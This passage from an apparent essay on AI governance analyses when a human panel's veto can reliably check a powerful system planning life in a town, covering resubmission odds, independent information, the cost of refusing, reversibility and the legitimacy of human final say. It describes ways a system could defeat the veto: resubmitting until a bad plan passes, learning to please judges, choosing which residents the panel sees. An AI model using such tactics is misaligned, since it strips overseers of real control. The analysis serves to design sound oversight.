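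| Veto | They can stop a plan, and nobody uses them to train the system or rank plans | A bad plan goes ahead if it happens to fall in one of the panel's blind spots |

Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses by predicted approval. Stuart Armstrong's siren worlds show what can go wrong when a powerful search uses approval this way. Vetoing plans is easier for the judges, because they only have to notice when a plan would make life unacceptable rather than recognise the best life for twenty thousand people.

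A veto can easily turn back into a rule for choosing if the system responds to each refusal by submitting another plan. Suppose the panel wrongly passes 10% of bad plans. If all the system's plans are bad and the panel's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20. The designers should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep last year's plan in force after a refusal. Explaining each refusal would help the residents hold the panel to account, but it would also teach the system what the panel looks for.

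Keeping the verdicts out of training doesn't stop a system from predicting them. If the system has learned elsewhere to please whoever judges it, it may try to please the panel too. The veto gives much better protection when the system isn't trying to do this, so the designers have good reason to run a test like Højmark and colleagues' before relying on the veto.

### What a working veto needs

To stop a bad plan, the panel has to find out what the plan does, recognise that this is bad, and be willing to refuse, and the refusal has to change what happens. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the veto stops 41% of bad plans. If one step almost always fails, improving the other three helps very little.

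To find out what a plan does, the panel needs information that the system did not select. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 residents are badly off. If the panel picks 40 residents at random, it has an 87% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the system picks the 40, the chance could be zero. The residents must also be able to talk without it listening, and some records must come from people who don't depend on the system.

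The members also need standards that they didn't learn from the system they are judging, even though no upbringing is neutral. The panel could include people from places the system doesn't run. Before seeing any of the system's material, each member could write down what would make them refuse. They should be able to change their minds later, but they would have to explain why. Independent standards can still be bad, and a panel of outsiders might reject a harmless way of life because it is unfamiliar.

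A panel's willingness to refuse a plan depends on how much harm refusing would do. Suppose a bad plan would do 10 units of harm and refusing any plan would do *C* units. A panel that wants to minimise expected harm should refuse when the probability that the plan is bad is higher than *C*/10. If *C* is 2, the panel should refuse when it is more than 20% sure the plan is bad. If refusing would close the clinics for months and *C* is 9, it should refuse only when it is more than 90% sure. The members have the same legal power in both cases, but they will hardly ever use it in the second. The town can limit the harm from refusing by having a simpler plan ready and enough trained people to carry it out. The members also need to know that their own housing, jobs and medical care won't suffer if they refuse.

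Finally, people have to be able to reverse what they have approved, because the harm may appear only later. If the panel has a 30% chance each year of noticing that a plan is bad, the plan lasts a little over three years on average if the panel can cancel it, and permanently if it can't. The town could try a new arrangement on a few streets first, and keep the old clinic open until it's clear that the new one works. Being able to reverse a plan helps only while people can still notice the harm. If the plan also changes what residents and inspectors expect from life, they may become less likely to notice the harm each year, until nobody wants to reverse the plan.

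Meeting these conditions takes money and time, and it means giving up some of the benefits of a very capable system. Some decisions can't be reversed, such as whether a child grows up in the town. For those, the panel has to rely on the other conditions and should demand much stronger evidence before it agrees.

### Who has the right to decide?

One can defend giving people the final say without claiming that they judge well. On this view, people are entitled to decide how they live, and no one else may overrule them for their own good. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Likewise, an AI system would wrong people by overruling them, even if it knew better than they did what was good for them.

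Another argument for keeping people as the last check is that they would need a reason to believe a system judged wellbeing better than they do before giving it the final say. They could check its record on questions they can settle themselves, such as whether a treatment reduced pain. But on questions about what makes a life good, they would have to rely on the same human judgement the system was supposed to replace.

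But a right to decide is not evidence that the decision is correct. The patient who refuses the operation may die of a mistake she had every right to make. If the residents approve of their town, that may settle whether the system is allowed to continue, but not whether their lives are going well.

The argument also supports a veto much more strongly than it supports the other two uses of approval. The patient's right to refuse doesn't mean that the surgeon should do whatever would please her most, or that anyone should train a system to maximise her satisfaction. Her consent also means little if the surgeon hid her test results or will throw her out of the hospital for refusing. Anyone who defends the human final say on grounds of legitimacy therefore has as much reason as anyone else to insist that people have independent information and can refuse without serious harm to themselves.

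The hardest cases arise when people decide for others. If the residents reject a water treatment that would have worked, some of the 30 people who die each year may be children who had no vote. Someone who strictly defends people's right to the final say has to accept those deaths as a consequence of self-government. A more moderate defender could let people agree in advance on limits that no majority may cross, and have courts enforce them. People would still hold final authority, but no single vote would be the last check.

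The view also raises the question of which people should decide. A patient has authority over her own body, but twelve visitors have no comparable authority over a town they will leave at the end of the week. They can uncover facts that the residents don't know and speak up for people the majority ignores. When the facts are clear and the remaining disagreement is about how to live, as with the curfew, the families it would affect have a better claim to make the final decision. That includes the teenagers, who would have to be home by nine and are mostly too young to vote.
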